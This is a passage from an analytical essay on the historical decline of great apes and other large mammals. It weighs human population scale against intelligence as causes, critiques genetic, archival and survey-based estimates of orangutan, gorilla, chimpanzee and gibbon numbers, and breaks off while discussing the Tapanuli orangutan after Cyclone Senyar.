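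Svenning and colleagues argue against climate explanations on the grounds that large animals had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them colder. Earlier climate shifts did cause extinctions, but not disproportionately among the largest animals. Most of the species that died out in this wave lived in temperate or tropical places rather than on the frozen steppe, and many ate a wide range of foods. Horses and muskoxen did well when people reintroduced them to regions where they had died out. In eastern North America, spores from dung fungi indicate that large herbivores had declined before the Younger Dryas began.

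Much of the disagreement is about whether the last ice age was unusual. Svenning's team says that sudden climate swings had been typical of ice ages for at least 1.5 million years. Li's team says that these swings came almost twice as often in the last ice age as in the one before, too fast for many species to adapt. Stewart's team makes a similar argument about the Younger Dryas, when seasons became more extreme and vegetation in some places changed within a century.

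Faster climate swings might explain why more animals died, but they don't explain very well why species disappeared at such different times on different continents and islands. Those differences in timing are the best evidence that humans were involved. I find this evidence less convincing for North America, where people arrived close to the time the climate changed sharply, than for Australia or New Zealand.

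### Why Africa and southern Asia lost less

The apes live in the two parts of the world where large animals survived best. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) gives the last known dates of all 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. The table uses the paper's regional counts, which cover species native to only one region.

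| Region | Arrival of *Homo sapiens* (years ago) | Mammal species 126,000 years ago | Species today | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | evolved there | 1,027 | 1,012 | 1.5% |
| Eurasia | gradual spread from Africa | 1,268 | 1,237 | 2.4% |
| South America | 24,000–12,000 | 1,055 | 1,001 | 5.1% |
| North America | 24,000–12,000 | 595 | 555 | 6.7% |
| Madagascar | 10,000–4,000 (disputed) | 212 | 191 | 9.9% |
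| Australia | 65,000–44,000 | 513 | 451 | 12.1% |
| Caribbean | 7,000–4,000 | 92 | 45 | 51.1% |

The percentages look low because they include bats and mice, which mostly survived. They also include recent extinctions, which raise Australia's figure in particular. Even so, losses were lowest in the regions where people and their ancestors had lived longest.

The usual explanation is that all large animals in these regions, as has been suggested for African apes, learned or evolved to cope with human hunters through long exposure to them. Svenning and colleagues admit that nobody knows exactly what the adaptation was. It could have been wariness or faster breeding. People in these regions may also have carried more diseases and parasites that had evolved alongside them, which would have kept the human population down.

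Another possibility is that the most vulnerable species had already died out. Africa lost many large herbivores and all its sabre-toothed cats long before *Homo sapiens* appeared, and southern Asia lost *Gigantopithecus*, a giant ground-living ape. If earlier human relatives caused some of those extinctions, the living apes are the species that survived a long period of such losses, so their later coexistence with people is poor evidence that small human populations were harmless.

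Bibi and Cantalapiedra, in *Plio-Pleistocene African megaherbivore losses associated with community biomass restructuring*, dispute that early human relatives were to blame. They estimated body sizes from 7,430 fossil teeth and found that Africa's largest animals began dwindling about four million years ago, before the oldest known stone tools, which are 3.3 million years old. They also inferred from the shape of the teeth that plant growth fell to about a third of its former level over the same period. They argue that Africa's losses rivalled those of other continents but came much earlier, and that a changing environment was the likely cause. Whatever the cause, these losses would have left Africa with fewer vulnerable species by the time modern people spread across it.

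### Human numbers, land and brain size

Andermann's team also tested what best predicts extinctions. They let the extinction rate depend on one factor at a time, simulated the fall in the number of mammal species, and compared the result with the actual record. Simulations based on human population size were 96% accurate, effectively the same as the 97% for those based on the area of land people occupied. Simulations based on global temperature were 64% accurate, hardly better than the 59% from a model with a constant extinction rate.

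These percentages slightly overstate the case for the human models. Extinctions and human numbers both accelerated towards the present, so almost any other variable that rose late would also have scored well. The result is strong evidence against global temperature as the main cause, but weaker evidence for population size in particular.

A constant gap in intelligence predicts a constant extinction rate, and the model that assumed a constant rate scored 59%. Defenders of the gap view can fairly answer that the gap only endangers animals that people can reach. Land occupied would then be the right measure, and it predicted extinctions as well as population size did. But people had reached nearly all the available land by about 10,000 years ago, after which the land model's predictions diverge from the record. Extinction rates rose again between 2,300 and 600 years ago, and once more between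 180 and 120 years ago. First contact can account for the early waves in Australia and the Americas, but the later increases require a cause that kept growing.

Inborn ability barely varies among modern people, which weakens any test that involves only them. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* by going back four million years. Over that time, the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) grew from under 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500. The team compared this growth with the fossils of 88 carnivore species. As brains grew, extinction rates rose among carnivores heavier than about 21 kg but stayed flat among smaller ones.

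Shrinking forest cover explained the pattern about as well as brain size did, and the two were so closely correlated that the team could not separate them using fossils alone. The team therefore examined how the share of large species among living African carnivores varies with climate and forest cover. Those patterns suggest that past changes in climate and vegetation should have left that share almost unchanged. In North America, which had no hominins then, the share of large carnivores held steady or rose slightly.

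This is the best direct evidence for the gap view, but it has two weaknesses. First, many things changed steadily in one direction over those four million years, including plant growth, which Bibi and Cantalapiedra measured but Faurby's team did not test. Second, the mechanism Faurby's team proposes depends partly on the number of hominins. Cleverer hominins could eat more kinds of food and defend themselves better, so more of them survived, and together they took more meat from other predators. The team thinks they first did so by scavenging and by driving carnivores off their kills. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* argues that hominins hunted for themselves instead of stealing kills, but it also suggests that their growing density put pressure on other predators. If either account is right, greater intelligence harmed other predators largely by increasing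 the scale of hominin expansion.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, only a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe, while chimpanzees and gorillas survived. No other species was closer to modern humans in mental ability. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, hunted big game and used fire. If a larger gap in intelligence put a species at greater risk, they should have been the safest.

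Competition is one explanation. The two groups wanted the same game, shelter and territory, and in that situation a slight advantage is enough for one to replace the other. If one population outgrows the other by 2% per generation, the ratio between them changes about fiftyfold in 200 generations, or roughly 5,000 years. The advantage could have been mental, but better clothing, wider trading networks or a steady supply of newcomers would have had the same effect.

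Modern humans also absorbed some Neanderthals. Most people outside Africa carry Neanderthal DNA, usually around 2%, so the two groups had children together. A small population that keeps losing members to a larger one can disappear without any killing. But interbreeding alone does not show how many Neanderthals joined modern human groups and how many died out.

The third explanation is that Neanderthals were already few. Their genomes have little variation, and some individuals had closely related parents. Small, isolated groups can die out through inbreeding or a run of bad years, even with no competitor nearby. But small numbers alone don't easily explain the timing, because Neanderthals had survived hundreds of thousands of years of harsh climate before modern humans arrived. Their small numbers probably made them vulnerable, and the arrival of modern humans then drove them to extinction.

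These extinctions also weaken the case for linking individual intelligence to the damage a species does to others. Archaic humans hunted large animals capably, but only the expansion of modern humans coincided with extinctions across whole continents. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to population density and culture.

### Madagascar's giant lemurs

Madagascar's extinct lemurs are the closest parallel to the great apes. They were large, slow-breeding primates, and the biggest weighed about as much as a gorilla. All the giant species died out, while many smaller lemurs survive.

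Researchers disagree about how long people lived beside Madagascar's giant lemurs. Andermann and colleagues use an arrival date between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago and find that extinctions on the island sped up between about 4,700 and 1,400 years ago. Svenning and colleagues place the megafauna's disappearance around 1,000 years ago. If these dates are right, people and giant lemurs shared the island for at least 3,000 years. The early arrival date depends heavily on apparent cut marks on animal bones, which some archaeologists do not accept as evidence of butchery. If people came only within the last 2,000 years or so, the lemurs vanished quickly, as Spehar's team described when comparing them with orangutans.

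Cattle herding became widespread on the island in the later first millennium, shortly before or during the final losses. Herders burned woodland for pasture, and herding supported more people than foraging did. If the early arrival date is right, this is a good case for the scale view, because the lemurs lived with foragers for thousands of years and disappeared when people began to use the land differently. If the late date is right, herding began too soon after people arrived for us to separate the effects of the two.

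### What made a species vulnerable

A wide gap in intelligence was not enough to drive a species extinct. Mice are at least as far behind people in intelligence as mammoths were, yet few small mammals died out on the continents before modern times. Large animals typically breed slowly, which explains the difference much better and would also explain why Bergman's team found steeper declines in heavier species.

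Competition with people for food or land also mattered. Neanderthals and large carnivores competed with people for meat, and Madagascar's lemurs lost their forest to grazing. Animals in Australia, the Americas and the islands had not met human hunters before, which fits their heavy losses. But inexperience with human hunters cannot explain the disappearance of the Neanderthals, who had lived among other humans all along.

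Great apes breed slowly, which put them at risk from the start. The African species were exposed to human hunters for longer than any other apes. But they competed little with people for land, because foragers hunted in the forest and left most of the trees standing. This protected the apes until people wanted the land for crops.

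## Farmers, traders and firearms, from 5,000 years ago to 1900

Farmers first reached the apes' forests about 5,000 years ago. Commercial logging began in 1890 in Sabah, the Malaysian state in northern Borneo, and in the 1970s on Sumatra. If apes began to decline after farmers arrived but before logging began, industry worsened the decline but did not start it. That timing would also fit the scale view better than the gap view.

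### Two dates for the decline on Borneo

Two genetic studies disagree about when Bornean orangutans began to decline, although both used the same statistical model and three researchers worked on both. In *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans* (2006), Benoît Goossens and colleagues blamed recent forest clearance. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the decline began 200 to 2,000 years ago and suspected that farmers had caused it.

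Goossens's team collected droppings and shed hair along the Kinabatangan River in Sabah in 2001 and identified 200 orangutans from 14 microsatellites. A shrinking population loses its rare gene variants first, and all nine sampling areas had fewer rare variants than expected in a stable population. That test cannot date a decline, so the team also used a model that can. The model takes so much computing that they ran it on only 27 animals from one bank of the river and 26 from the other. The results for the two banks were almost identical. Effective population size fell from about 5,000 to about 30, which the team summarised as a loss of more than 95%. The median estimate for the start of the fall was 210 years ago.

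The range around that median is wide. The model gives a 10% chance that the decline began within the last 10 years and a 10% chance that it began more than 1,900 years ago. Goossens and colleagues relied mostly on the peak of the probability curve, which falls in the last few decades, when logging was heaviest. But a curve with such a long tail into the past will usually peak near the present, wherever its median is, and more than half of the probability here falls before 1890. The team also argued against farmers as the cause because the model gives little chance that the decline began before farmers arrived 5,000 years ago. But farmers could still have started it 500 or 2,000 years ago.

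The assumed generation length matters even more, as it does in Sharma's study. Goossens's team used 8 years, and using the more realistic 25 makes every date about three times as old. The median moves to about 660 years ago, and the chance that the decline began after 1890 drops from more than a third to about a fifth. Roughly two-thirds of the probability falls between the arrival of farmers and the start of commercial logging, close to Sharma and colleagues' conclusion. Goossens and colleagues reported that doubling or tripling the generation length made no real difference. That is true of their case against ice-age climate and prehistoric hunters, but not of their choice of logging over farming as the cause.

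Sampling explains some of the remaining disagreement. Sharma's team reanalysed one of the two Kinabatangan populations using only the 12 markers available for all six of the team's sites. The range of possible dates widened, and the median moved back to at least 358 years ago. Dropping two markers therefore seems to have made the decline look about 150 years older, or more.

The sites also seem to have had different histories. The populations at the Kinabatangan and at Tuanan, in the south of the island, probably began to decline within the last 500 years, and their effective sizes fell 71- to 111-fold. Those at three other sites probably began to decline earlier and fell 35- to 46-fold. Goossens and colleagues may therefore have worked where the decline was unusually late and steep. Population structure, which can produce a false sign of decline, explains less of the disagreement. Goossens's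 team found little genetic difference between groups on the same bank of the river, and pooling did not remove the decline that Sharma's team found.

Models of this kind may also date declines too early. Northern hairy-nosed wombats in Australia fell from thousands to fewer than 30 in roughly a century, yet a related model indicated a much longer decline. If the orangutan dates are also too early, logging could still be the main cause. At most of the sites, the decline more likely than not began before 1890, but neither study establishes this.

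### A small population of gorillas

The Cross River gorillas, a subspecies of western gorilla, live in the hills along the border between Nigeria and Cameroon and number only 200 to 300. In *Historical sampling reveals dramatic demographic changes in western gorilla populations*, Thalmann, Wegmann and colleagues (2011) were able to use older DNA, taken from the teeth of gorillas in a Berlin museum. Most of these gorillas came from a mission station that supplied skulls between 1904 and 1907. Fourteen of the 35 specimens gave usable results, which the team compared with DNA from the droppings of 71 living gorillas.

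Genetic diversity was slightly higher in the museum sample than in living gorillas, at 0.701 against 0.679 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the team repeatedly drew 14 living gorillas at random, about one draw in ten was at least as diverse as the museum sample. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that diversity fell during the twentieth century.

To look further back, the team simulated many possible histories and kept those that best matched the DNA. In the best match, the Cross River gorillas split from western lowland gorillas about 17,800 years ago, stopped exchanging animals with them about 420 years ago, and began to decline about 320 years ago. Their effective population size then fell about 60-fold, to 271, over 16 generations, a loss of 23% per generation or about 1.3% a year. Slightly more deaths than births each year would have been enough to cause this decline, without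 any massacre.

The team's assumptions partly determined this date, so the date alone does not establish that the decline began before industry. Every simulated decline began at least 10 generations, or 200 years, ago, so the model could not have produced a start date in the later nineteenth century or the twentieth. The 95% interval runs from 200 to 2,825 years ago, and its lower end is that limit. The interval also includes the arrival of the first farmers in north-western Cameroon, which may have happened 2,500 years ago. The size of the fall is uncertain too, with an interval from about fourfold to a hundredfold, and a hundredfold was the most that the model allowed.

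The table sets the dates side by side. The second row applies the 25-year generation to the results of Goossens and colleagues.

| Population | Animals in the dating analysis | Markers | Generation length | Start of decline (years ago) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinabatangan orangutans | 27 and 26 | 14 | 8 years | 210 (80% range 10–1,900) | Goossens and colleagues |
| Kinabatangan orangutans | 27 and 26 | 14 | 25 years | about 660 (80% range about 30–5,900) | converted from Goossens and colleagues |
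| Orangutans at six sites | 126 | 12 | 8 years | site medians 358–1,499 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Orangutans at six sites | 126 | 12 | 25 years | site medians 1,188–4,685 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Cross River gorillas | 85, plus 92 western lowland gorillas | 8 | 20 years | 320 (95% interval 200–2,825) | Thalmann and colleagues |

### Boom and collapse in the Congo Basin

Farming spread through much of the African apes' range with the Bantu languages. Bantu speakers moved through the Central African rainforest about 4,400 years ago, according to *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route*. Archaeological traces of farming in the west of the region are somewhat younger. In *Climatic and cultural changes in the west Congo Basin forests*, Oslisly, White and colleagues (2013) compiled 586 radiocarbon dates from 328 sites and used the number per century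 as a rough guide to population.

About 3,500 years ago, hunter-gatherers in this record gave way to settlers who made pottery and polished stone hoes. A drier climate was breaking up the forest, which probably made it easier to enter. Iron smelting appeared in southern Cameroon about 2,800 years ago and spread south over the next 900 years. Iron tools made it easier to clear fields, and the furnaces burned large amounts of charcoal. The number of Iron Age sites peaked about 1,900 years ago. Oslisly's team thinks that drought and people together may have removed as much forest in this period as was lost in the past century.

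Settlement sites then became much rarer from about 1,600 years ago (roughly 350 CE), and the forest interior of southern Cameroon, Gabon and the northern Republic of Congo has no dated sites from between 1,300 and 900 years ago. Nobody knows the cause. The climate may have become too wet for millet, or disease may have spread through the crowded villages. Oslisly and colleagues also mention the severe cooling of 535–536 CE, but by then the number of sites had been falling for almost two centuries. The forest grew back, and new groups of iron workers moved in from about 1,000 years ago.

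The human collapse could be a good test of the two views. The remaining people were no less intelligent than their ancestors, so the cognitive gap stayed the same while the scale of expansion shrank. If ape numbers fell during the boom and recovered after the collapse, that would strongly support the scale view. Apes had enough time to recover, since a population growing by only 1% a year increases about twentyfold in 300 years.

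Oslisly and colleagues have no evidence on ape numbers in those centuries, and the existing gorilla genetics doesn't fill the gap. The whole-genome curves stop too early, and the Cross River model allows only a single decline with no recovery. The human record also has gaps. Two-thirds of the sites lie in mixed forest and savanna, where archaeologists can search more easily, and foragers leave far less datable charcoal than iron workers do. Hunters may therefore have used forests where the record shows no people.

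The best hint of a recovery comes from modern times. After people left parts of north-eastern Gabon and north-western Congo, apes in the regrown forest reached unusually high densities, until Ebola killed many of them. African apes can evidently benefit when people leave, but no one knows whether they did 1,300 years ago.

### What collectors found on Borneo

Nineteenth-century collectors found orangutans much more easily than fieldworkers do today. The British naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace collected 29 on Borneo in 1855. The Italian botanist Odoardo Beccari shot or saw 26 in 37 days, and the German zoologist Emil Selenka acquired about 400 specimens between 1892 and 1895.

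Meijaard and colleagues used such records in 2010 to compare expeditions, and found that daily encounters had fallen about sixfold since 1850, or threefold when they matched the survey methods. They left out recent surveys of timber plantations and of badly logged or burnt forest, so habitat destruction at the survey sites explains little of the drop. The surveyors hadn't moved to poorer country either, since both old and new expeditions went mainly to the coastal lowlands.

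The comparison is less helpful about when the drop began. The team fitted a steady decline of about 1.2% a year, which implies that encounters had already fallen by some 45% between 1850 and 1900. But the team had too few trips from 1900 to the 1960s to check whether the decline was steady. Encounters could have stayed stable until the mid-twentieth century and then collapsed, and the fitted line would look much the same.

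Meijaard and colleagues considered several causes besides the loss of forest. Wallace and Beccari described orangutans that were less inclined to flee than wild ones are today, so the animals may have become harder to see. The team doubts that this explains the whole drop, because orangutans live mostly alone and have little chance to learn from another's death. They also found no record of an epidemic among wild orangutans, and concluded that hunting was the best explanation.

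They link the hunting to where people could safely go. Borneo's swamp forests had sheltered many of the remaining orangutans because hardly anyone lived there until commercial collectors of timber and other forest products moved in during the nineteenth century. Head-hunting had also made long journeys dangerous. When colonial governments suppressed it, hunters could travel much further from their villages, and some people may have taken orangutan heads as trophies in place of human ones. Early twentieth-century travellers in southern Borneo found orangutans rare near villages but still common in swamps that people seldom visited.

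This account is plausible, but the genetic evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Meijaard and colleagues cite the Kinabatangan genetics in support of their hunting scenario, while Goossens and colleagues attribute the same decline to forest clearance. The DNA can help to date a fall in orangutan numbers, but it doesn't show whether hunting or forest loss caused it.

### Ground lost before the loggers came

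The Tapanuli orangutan, one of the two Sumatran species, now has fewer than 800 members, all in about 1,000 square kilometres of upland forest. In a later study, Meijaard and colleagues used colonial books, newspapers and museum records to map its former range, which they estimated at 40,796 square kilometres in the 1890s and 21,313 in the 1940s. If both estimates are right, the species lost nearly half of its range in about 50 years, decades before commercial logging began on Sumatra.

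However, the two maps use different sources, so some of the apparent loss may come from differences in the records. The later one uses a map from 1935 that wrongly marked the orangutans of Batang Toru, the forest where the species still survives, as extinct. Some early sightings may have been of wandering males far from any breeding population. The figures also measure the whole area over which orangutans were spread, including large parts they did not occupy.

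It is more certain that several populations disappeared while large forests still stood around them. Farmers had already divided the region's forest. In 1824, a European visitor saw cultivated hills north of Batang Toru with almost no trees except on a few summits, and by the 1930s forest covered only 48% of the Tapanuli district. Female orangutans stay close to where they were born, so new females rarely reach a patch where hunters have killed the others. Meijaard and colleagues therefore suspect that hunting wiped out populations that farming had isolated. However, they found no account of orangutan hunting in the areas where the species has disappeared, and they infer it from practices elsewhere on Sumatra and on Borneo.

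### Four centuries of gibbons in China

Unlike the countries where great apes live, China has a written record of where apes lived over several centuries. Local officials compiled gazetteers, handbooks that described each county's economy, people and wildlife. Turvey, Crees and Di Fonzo (2015), in *Historical data as a baseline for conservation*, used 535 records of gibbons from 420 of these books. They accepted a record only if it clearly distinguished gibbons from monkeys or described a distinctive trait, such as long arms or singing.

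By 1600, gibbons had vanished from 17.5% of the regions whose gazetteers had once reported them. The share rose to 36.6% by 1850, 57.5% by 1900 and 84.4% by 1950. About as many regions lost their gibbons between 1850 and 1900 as in the previous 250 years. The rate of loss increased after 1850 in all 100 simulations of the record, which allowed for random variation. Poorer record-keeping is unlikely to explain the losses, because the gazetteers kept reporting tigers in most of the regions where gibbons had disappeared.

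The losses followed the spread of farmers. Gibbons disappeared first from the north and east and lasted longest in the mountains of the south-west, which matches the direction settlers moved. Forest still covered about half of southern China in 1700, and people cleared much of it over the next 150 years. The gibbons' range was already significantly more broken up by 1750, a century before the losses accelerated. After gibbons had disappeared from every neighbouring region, isolated populations continued to be recorded for 43 years on average, and one for 172.

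These delays affect how we date the decline of the great apes. A region counts as occupied until its last gibbons disappear, so gibbons must have become scarce well before the gazetteers stopped mentioning them. Likewise, farmers who cleared fields in the nineteenth century may have doomed great ape populations that died out in the early twentieth. The gibbon dates don't apply to Borneo or the Congo Basin, where far fewer people farmed. Still, gibbons kept most of their range in the time of the foragers and lost more than half of it in China before 1900, mainly to farmers with hand tools.

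### Guns and buyers

Firearms reached the Cross River region in the eighteenth century, according to Thalmann and colleagues, and became more common and more effective from the mid-nineteenth century. On Sumatra, colonial writers described hunters who used shotguns alongside blowpipes and spears. In one account, hunters shot an orangutan with poisoned darts until it fell from the tree, then killed it with spears.

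None of these studies measures how many more apes a hunter killed with a gun than with older weapons. The difference was probably smaller for orangutans than for gorillas. A good blowpipe hunter who found an orangutan already had a fair chance of killing it. A spear hunter had to get close to a gorilla, which could badly injure him. With a gun, he could shoot from a safe distance and needed fewer companions. Guns made each hunter more effective without any change in inborn ability, which favours the scale view.

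Trade could also increase one part of human expansion while reducing another. While guns were spreading, the slave trade was depopulating parts of the same region. Oslisly and colleagues cite an estimate of 18,000 slaves shipped from the coast of Gabon, which had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants. At Lopé, in the interior, forest spread into savanna during the same period, probably because fewer people were left to light fires. Apes there may have faced fewer but better-armed hunters and gained some forest.

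Demand from buyers may have mattered more than weapons. A family that hunts for food needs a limited amount of meat, but museums wanted long series of skulls, and plantation owners on Sumatra bought young orangutans. Catching an infant nearly always means killing its mother, so most sales of young orangutans also removed a breeding female from the population. Selenka's specimens alone come to about 100 orangutans a year. That would be 1% of a population of 10,000, which is about the highest annual loss the species can sustain even in good forest.

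## The twentieth century and after

Any percentage for the apes' decline in the twentieth century depends on a baseline for 1900, when nobody was counting them. The usual figure for chimpanzees is about a million. *Human-Borne Pathogens* (Köster, Lapuente and colleagues, 2022), a review of diseases that apes catch from people, repeats this figure alongside a present-day total of 172,000 to 300,000, but does not explain how the 1900 figure was estimated. A figure of 315,000 orangutans in 1900 also circulates, and its origin is just as hard to trace.

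### Guessing at 1900

Totals like these probably come from multiplying an area of suitable forest by a density measured much later, so they depend heavily on the density chosen. In *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem*, Carvalho, Stewart and colleagues (2022) estimated 0.86 chimpanzees per square kilometre in the forests of western Tanzania and 0.19 in the surrounding woodlands. Two million square kilometres would hold 1.7 million chimpanzees at the first density and 380,000 at the second. A million is therefore a reasonable guess, but so are 500,000 and 1.5 million. Recent densities may also be too low for 1900, because hunting and disease had reduced many populations before anyone measured them.

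The estimate of 315,000 orangutans in 1900 looks low. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, according to a 2018 study by Maria Voigt's team, cited in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* by Hadi, Siregar and colleagues. If the 1900 estimate is right, the loss in those 16 years, at the end of a long decline, equaled nearly a third of the 1900 population. That is possible, but a larger population in 1900 seems more likely.

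The common statement that orangutan numbers fell by more than 80% in about 75 years seems to be partly a forecast. Köster's team reports that the number of Bornean orangutans fell by more than 60% between 1950 and 2010, with a further 22% decline projected for 2010 to 2025. The total decline is 82% if both figures are shares of the 1950 population, but only 69% if the 22% is a share of the animals left in 2010.

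### Totals that rose while apes declined

Modern totals are unreliable in a different way. Estimates of the world's chimpanzees rose from about 200,000 in the 1980s to almost 300,000 in 2003 because surveyors had reached more forest, and no one had measured any growth in the population. Estimates have kept rising since. The country estimates for 2000 in State of the Apes' *African Great Ape Populations, by Range Country, 2000 and Most Recent Estimates* add up to between 152,000 and 255,000 chimpanzees, and the later ones, mostly from surveys between 2005 and 2015, add up to between 350,000 and 430,000.

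The change for western lowland gorillas is larger still, from about 95,000 to 363,000. In the Republic of Congo alone, the estimate rose from 34,000 to 216,000, and no gorilla population could grow sixfold in 13 years. Estimates also rose on Sumatra, where a survey found 14,600 orangutans, 8,000 more than earlier estimates. IBTimes UK's *Sumatran orangutan population double previous estimates but huge threats remain to species* attributes the difference to wider and more accurate surveys.

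Better surveys tend to find more apes, so a total that falls even as surveys improve is more trustworthy than one that rises. The figure for chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire fell from at least 10,500 to about 410, and the figure for Grauer's gorillas, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell from 16,900 to 3,800.

All this makes the century-long rate of decline very uncertain. A fall from a million chimpanzees to 300,000, roughly the older 2003 total, in 100 years is 1.2% a year. With the newer country estimates, the fall is about 60%, or between 0.8 and 0.9% a year. No one can say which rate is more accurate without a better figure for 1900.

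### Going back to the same forest

Surveyors avoid most of these problems by repeating a count in the same place with the same method. An error in the estimate of how long nests last then affects both counts about equally and mostly cancels out when the counts are compared.

In Gabon, Peter Walsh of Princeton University and his colleagues walked 4,800 km of forest counting nests. They estimated that gorilla and chimpanzee numbers together fell by 56% between the early 1980s and 2002, or about 4% a year. According to Scientific American's *Africa's Great Apes in Peril*, earlier assessments had used forest cover as a guide to ape numbers, and Gabon still had 80% of its forest cover. Walsh's team blamed illegal hunting and Ebola for the decline.

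The collapse in Côte d'Ivoire was faster. In 2007 Geneviève Campbell's team revisited forests that others had surveyed around 1990 and found 90% fewer chimpanzees, a fall of nearly 13% a year. In four of these forests, which together had an estimated 630 chimpanzees in 1990, the team found none. They walked only 9 to 15 km in each forest, so they could have missed a few animals, but there is little doubt about the scale of the loss, because a later estimate put the national population at 410.

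The most quoted figure covers all western chimpanzees, the subspecies that lives from Senegal to Ghana. Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, compared nest counts from two years at each of 20 sites. They averaged the results of two statistical models and got a decline of 6.53% a year, which compounds to 80.2% between 1990 and 2014.

The 80% figure is less reliable than it sounds. Few sites had surveys at both ends of the period. One pair of surveys was only two years apart, so the team had to apply an average annual rate to all 24 years. In one model, the 95% limits on the rate range from almost zero to 35% a year. The abstract reports a significant decline at 12 sites, but the results table shows one at only 11, along with a significant increase at another. Of the 20 sites, 14 are in Côte d'Ivoire, where the collapse was worst.

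Kühl and colleagues argue that the sample is representative because its sites hold about 25,000 of the 35,000 remaining animals. But about 17,700 of those live in one region, the Fouta Djallon highlands of Guinea, where the surveys in 1996 and 2011 showed no significant change.

The total also fits badly with other estimates. If 35,000 chimpanzees were left after a fall of 80%, there were about 177,000 in 1990, nearly as many as the accepted total for all chimpanzees at the time. At a constant rate of decline, about 90,000 would have remained in 2000, but the country estimates for that year in State of the Apes add up to between 25,000 and 53,000. Those estimates may well have been too low, as they were elsewhere. Still, a fall of 80% across the whole subspecies is not well established, unlike the collapse in Côte d'Ivoire.

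The largest survey covered western lowland gorillas. *Gorillas and chimpanzees*, a press notice from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, reports that the fieldwork took 167 person-years. The researchers estimated that there were more than 360,000 gorillas in 2013, a third more than previously thought, and found that the population was declining by 2.7% a year. If the decline has continued at that rate, about 250,000 are left today. The researchers also estimated that there were nearly 130,000 central chimpanzees. About 80% of the gorillas and chimpanzees live outside protected areas.

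Carvalho's team had surveys of western Tanzania from nearly every year between 2010 and 2020, which is unusual. They found that chimpanzees declined by 2.41% a year, while the forest shrank by 1.36% a year and the woodland by 0.32%. Chimpanzees also became scarcer within each type of vegetation, so the loss of trees cannot account for the whole decline.

### Gorillas from places that no longer have any

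Museum specimens provide some evidence for the decades before these surveys. *Significant loss of mitochondrial diversity within the last century* compares Grauer's gorillas that collectors took between 1910 and 1980 with living ones, whose DNA came mostly from droppings gathered in 2014. The researchers found 20 distinct versions of mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring, in the museum specimens and 11 in the living gorillas.

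The difference came almost entirely from places where gorillas have died out. Of the 68 museum specimens, 31 came from outside the present range, and the vanished populations at its northern and southern ends had eight versions found nowhere else. Within the present range, the old and new samples were about equally diverse. The team sampled only two living groups closely, but a larger sample would probably have made the old and new samples look even more alike.

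These specimens date the local extinctions much more directly than a genetic model can. Collectors shot gorillas in forests where none live now, so those populations died out within roughly the last century. The DNA is much weaker evidence of how many animals the subspecies lost. In the best-fitting simulations the population shrank 4.5-fold, but the 95% interval ranges from growth to a sixteenfold fall, and the researchers' own tests showed that they could hardly distinguish the two with their data.

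According to field counts, the worst losses came late in the century. The one closely monitored population, in Kahuzi-Biega National Park, lost about half its gorillas in 1999, during a civil war. But an expedition in the 1950s had already found the gorillas' habitat badly fragmented. Some of the groups that later died out may have been isolated for a long time, as with the gibbons of China. Mountain gorillas, the other eastern subspecies, had low genetic diversity before the recent losses. Museum specimens from 1913 to 1956 had only four versions of mitochondrial DNA.

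### Sumatra's new figures

In July 2026, Indonesia's forestry ministry announced new figures of 11,694 Sumatran and 716 Tapanuli orangutans, according to Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). The figures come from the study by Hadi's team, which counted nests along 208 lines between 2021 and 2023, many of them repeated from a 2011 survey.

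The study estimated that the number of Sumatran orangutans has fallen by 19.5% since 2011, or 1.8% a year. Onrizal (2026) explains in an Indonesian newspaper article, *Menyelamatkan Orangutan, Melampaui Luas Hutan*, that this figure compares the same area at both dates, with 13,846 animals in the first survey and about 11,146 in the second. The new national total includes areas outside this comparison, so setting it against the old total would have given a fall of only 16%. The true fall may be somewhat smaller than 19.5%, because the method assumes that surveyors see every nest directly above their line, and Hadi and colleagues found signs that theirs had missed some.

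It is harder to say how much of the decline is due to forest loss. The study's figure of 76% measures how closely forest loss tracks orangutan loss from one local population to another, although PanEco's *New study reveals* presents it as the share of the population change that forest loss accounts for. The figure would be just as high if every population had also lost an extra tenth of its animals to hunters. The 94,399 hectares of forest lost between 2011 and 2023 are only about 5% of the range, though much of it may have been lowland forest with many orangutans.

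The 76% may also be partly circular. In the most extreme case, the Tripa swamp lost more than half its forest and its estimated orangutan population fell from 212 to 52. Hadi's team had no permit to work there and predicted the 52 from a model that includes forest cover. The team suspects killing in Siranggas and Batu Ardan, where orangutans declined much more than the forest did. But it had only three survey lines in Siranggas and ten in Batu Ardan, and no earlier systematic survey of either to compare them with.

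Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026) reports another argument for causes other than forest loss. Annual forest loss was about 32% lower in 2017–2023 than in 2011–2016, yet orangutans kept declining. But two surveys a decade apart can't show whether the decline continued after forest loss slowed. Most of it could have happened in the first half of the period, when more forest was disappearing.

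The rate of decline limits how many orangutans people could be killing. *Outcomes of orangutan wild-to-wild translocations reveal conservation and welfare risks* lists estimates for Sumatra from 3.3% to 27.4% of the population a year, depending on the share of killings that officials are assumed to detect. An undisturbed orangutan population grows by 2% a year at best. If the population is shrinking by 1.8% a year, people can be removing about 4% at most, so only the lowest estimate is believable, and even that is well above what the species can sustain.

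### The Tapanuli orangutan after Cyclone Senyar

The count of 716 Tapanuli orangutans is slightly below earlier estimates of just under 800. Inside Climate News' *The World's Rarest Great Ape Is Worse Off Than We Thought* notes that better survey techniques could explain the difference. The count is also out of date because in November 2025, Cyclone Senyar brought several days of extreme rain to the hills of Batang Toru, the only place the species lives.

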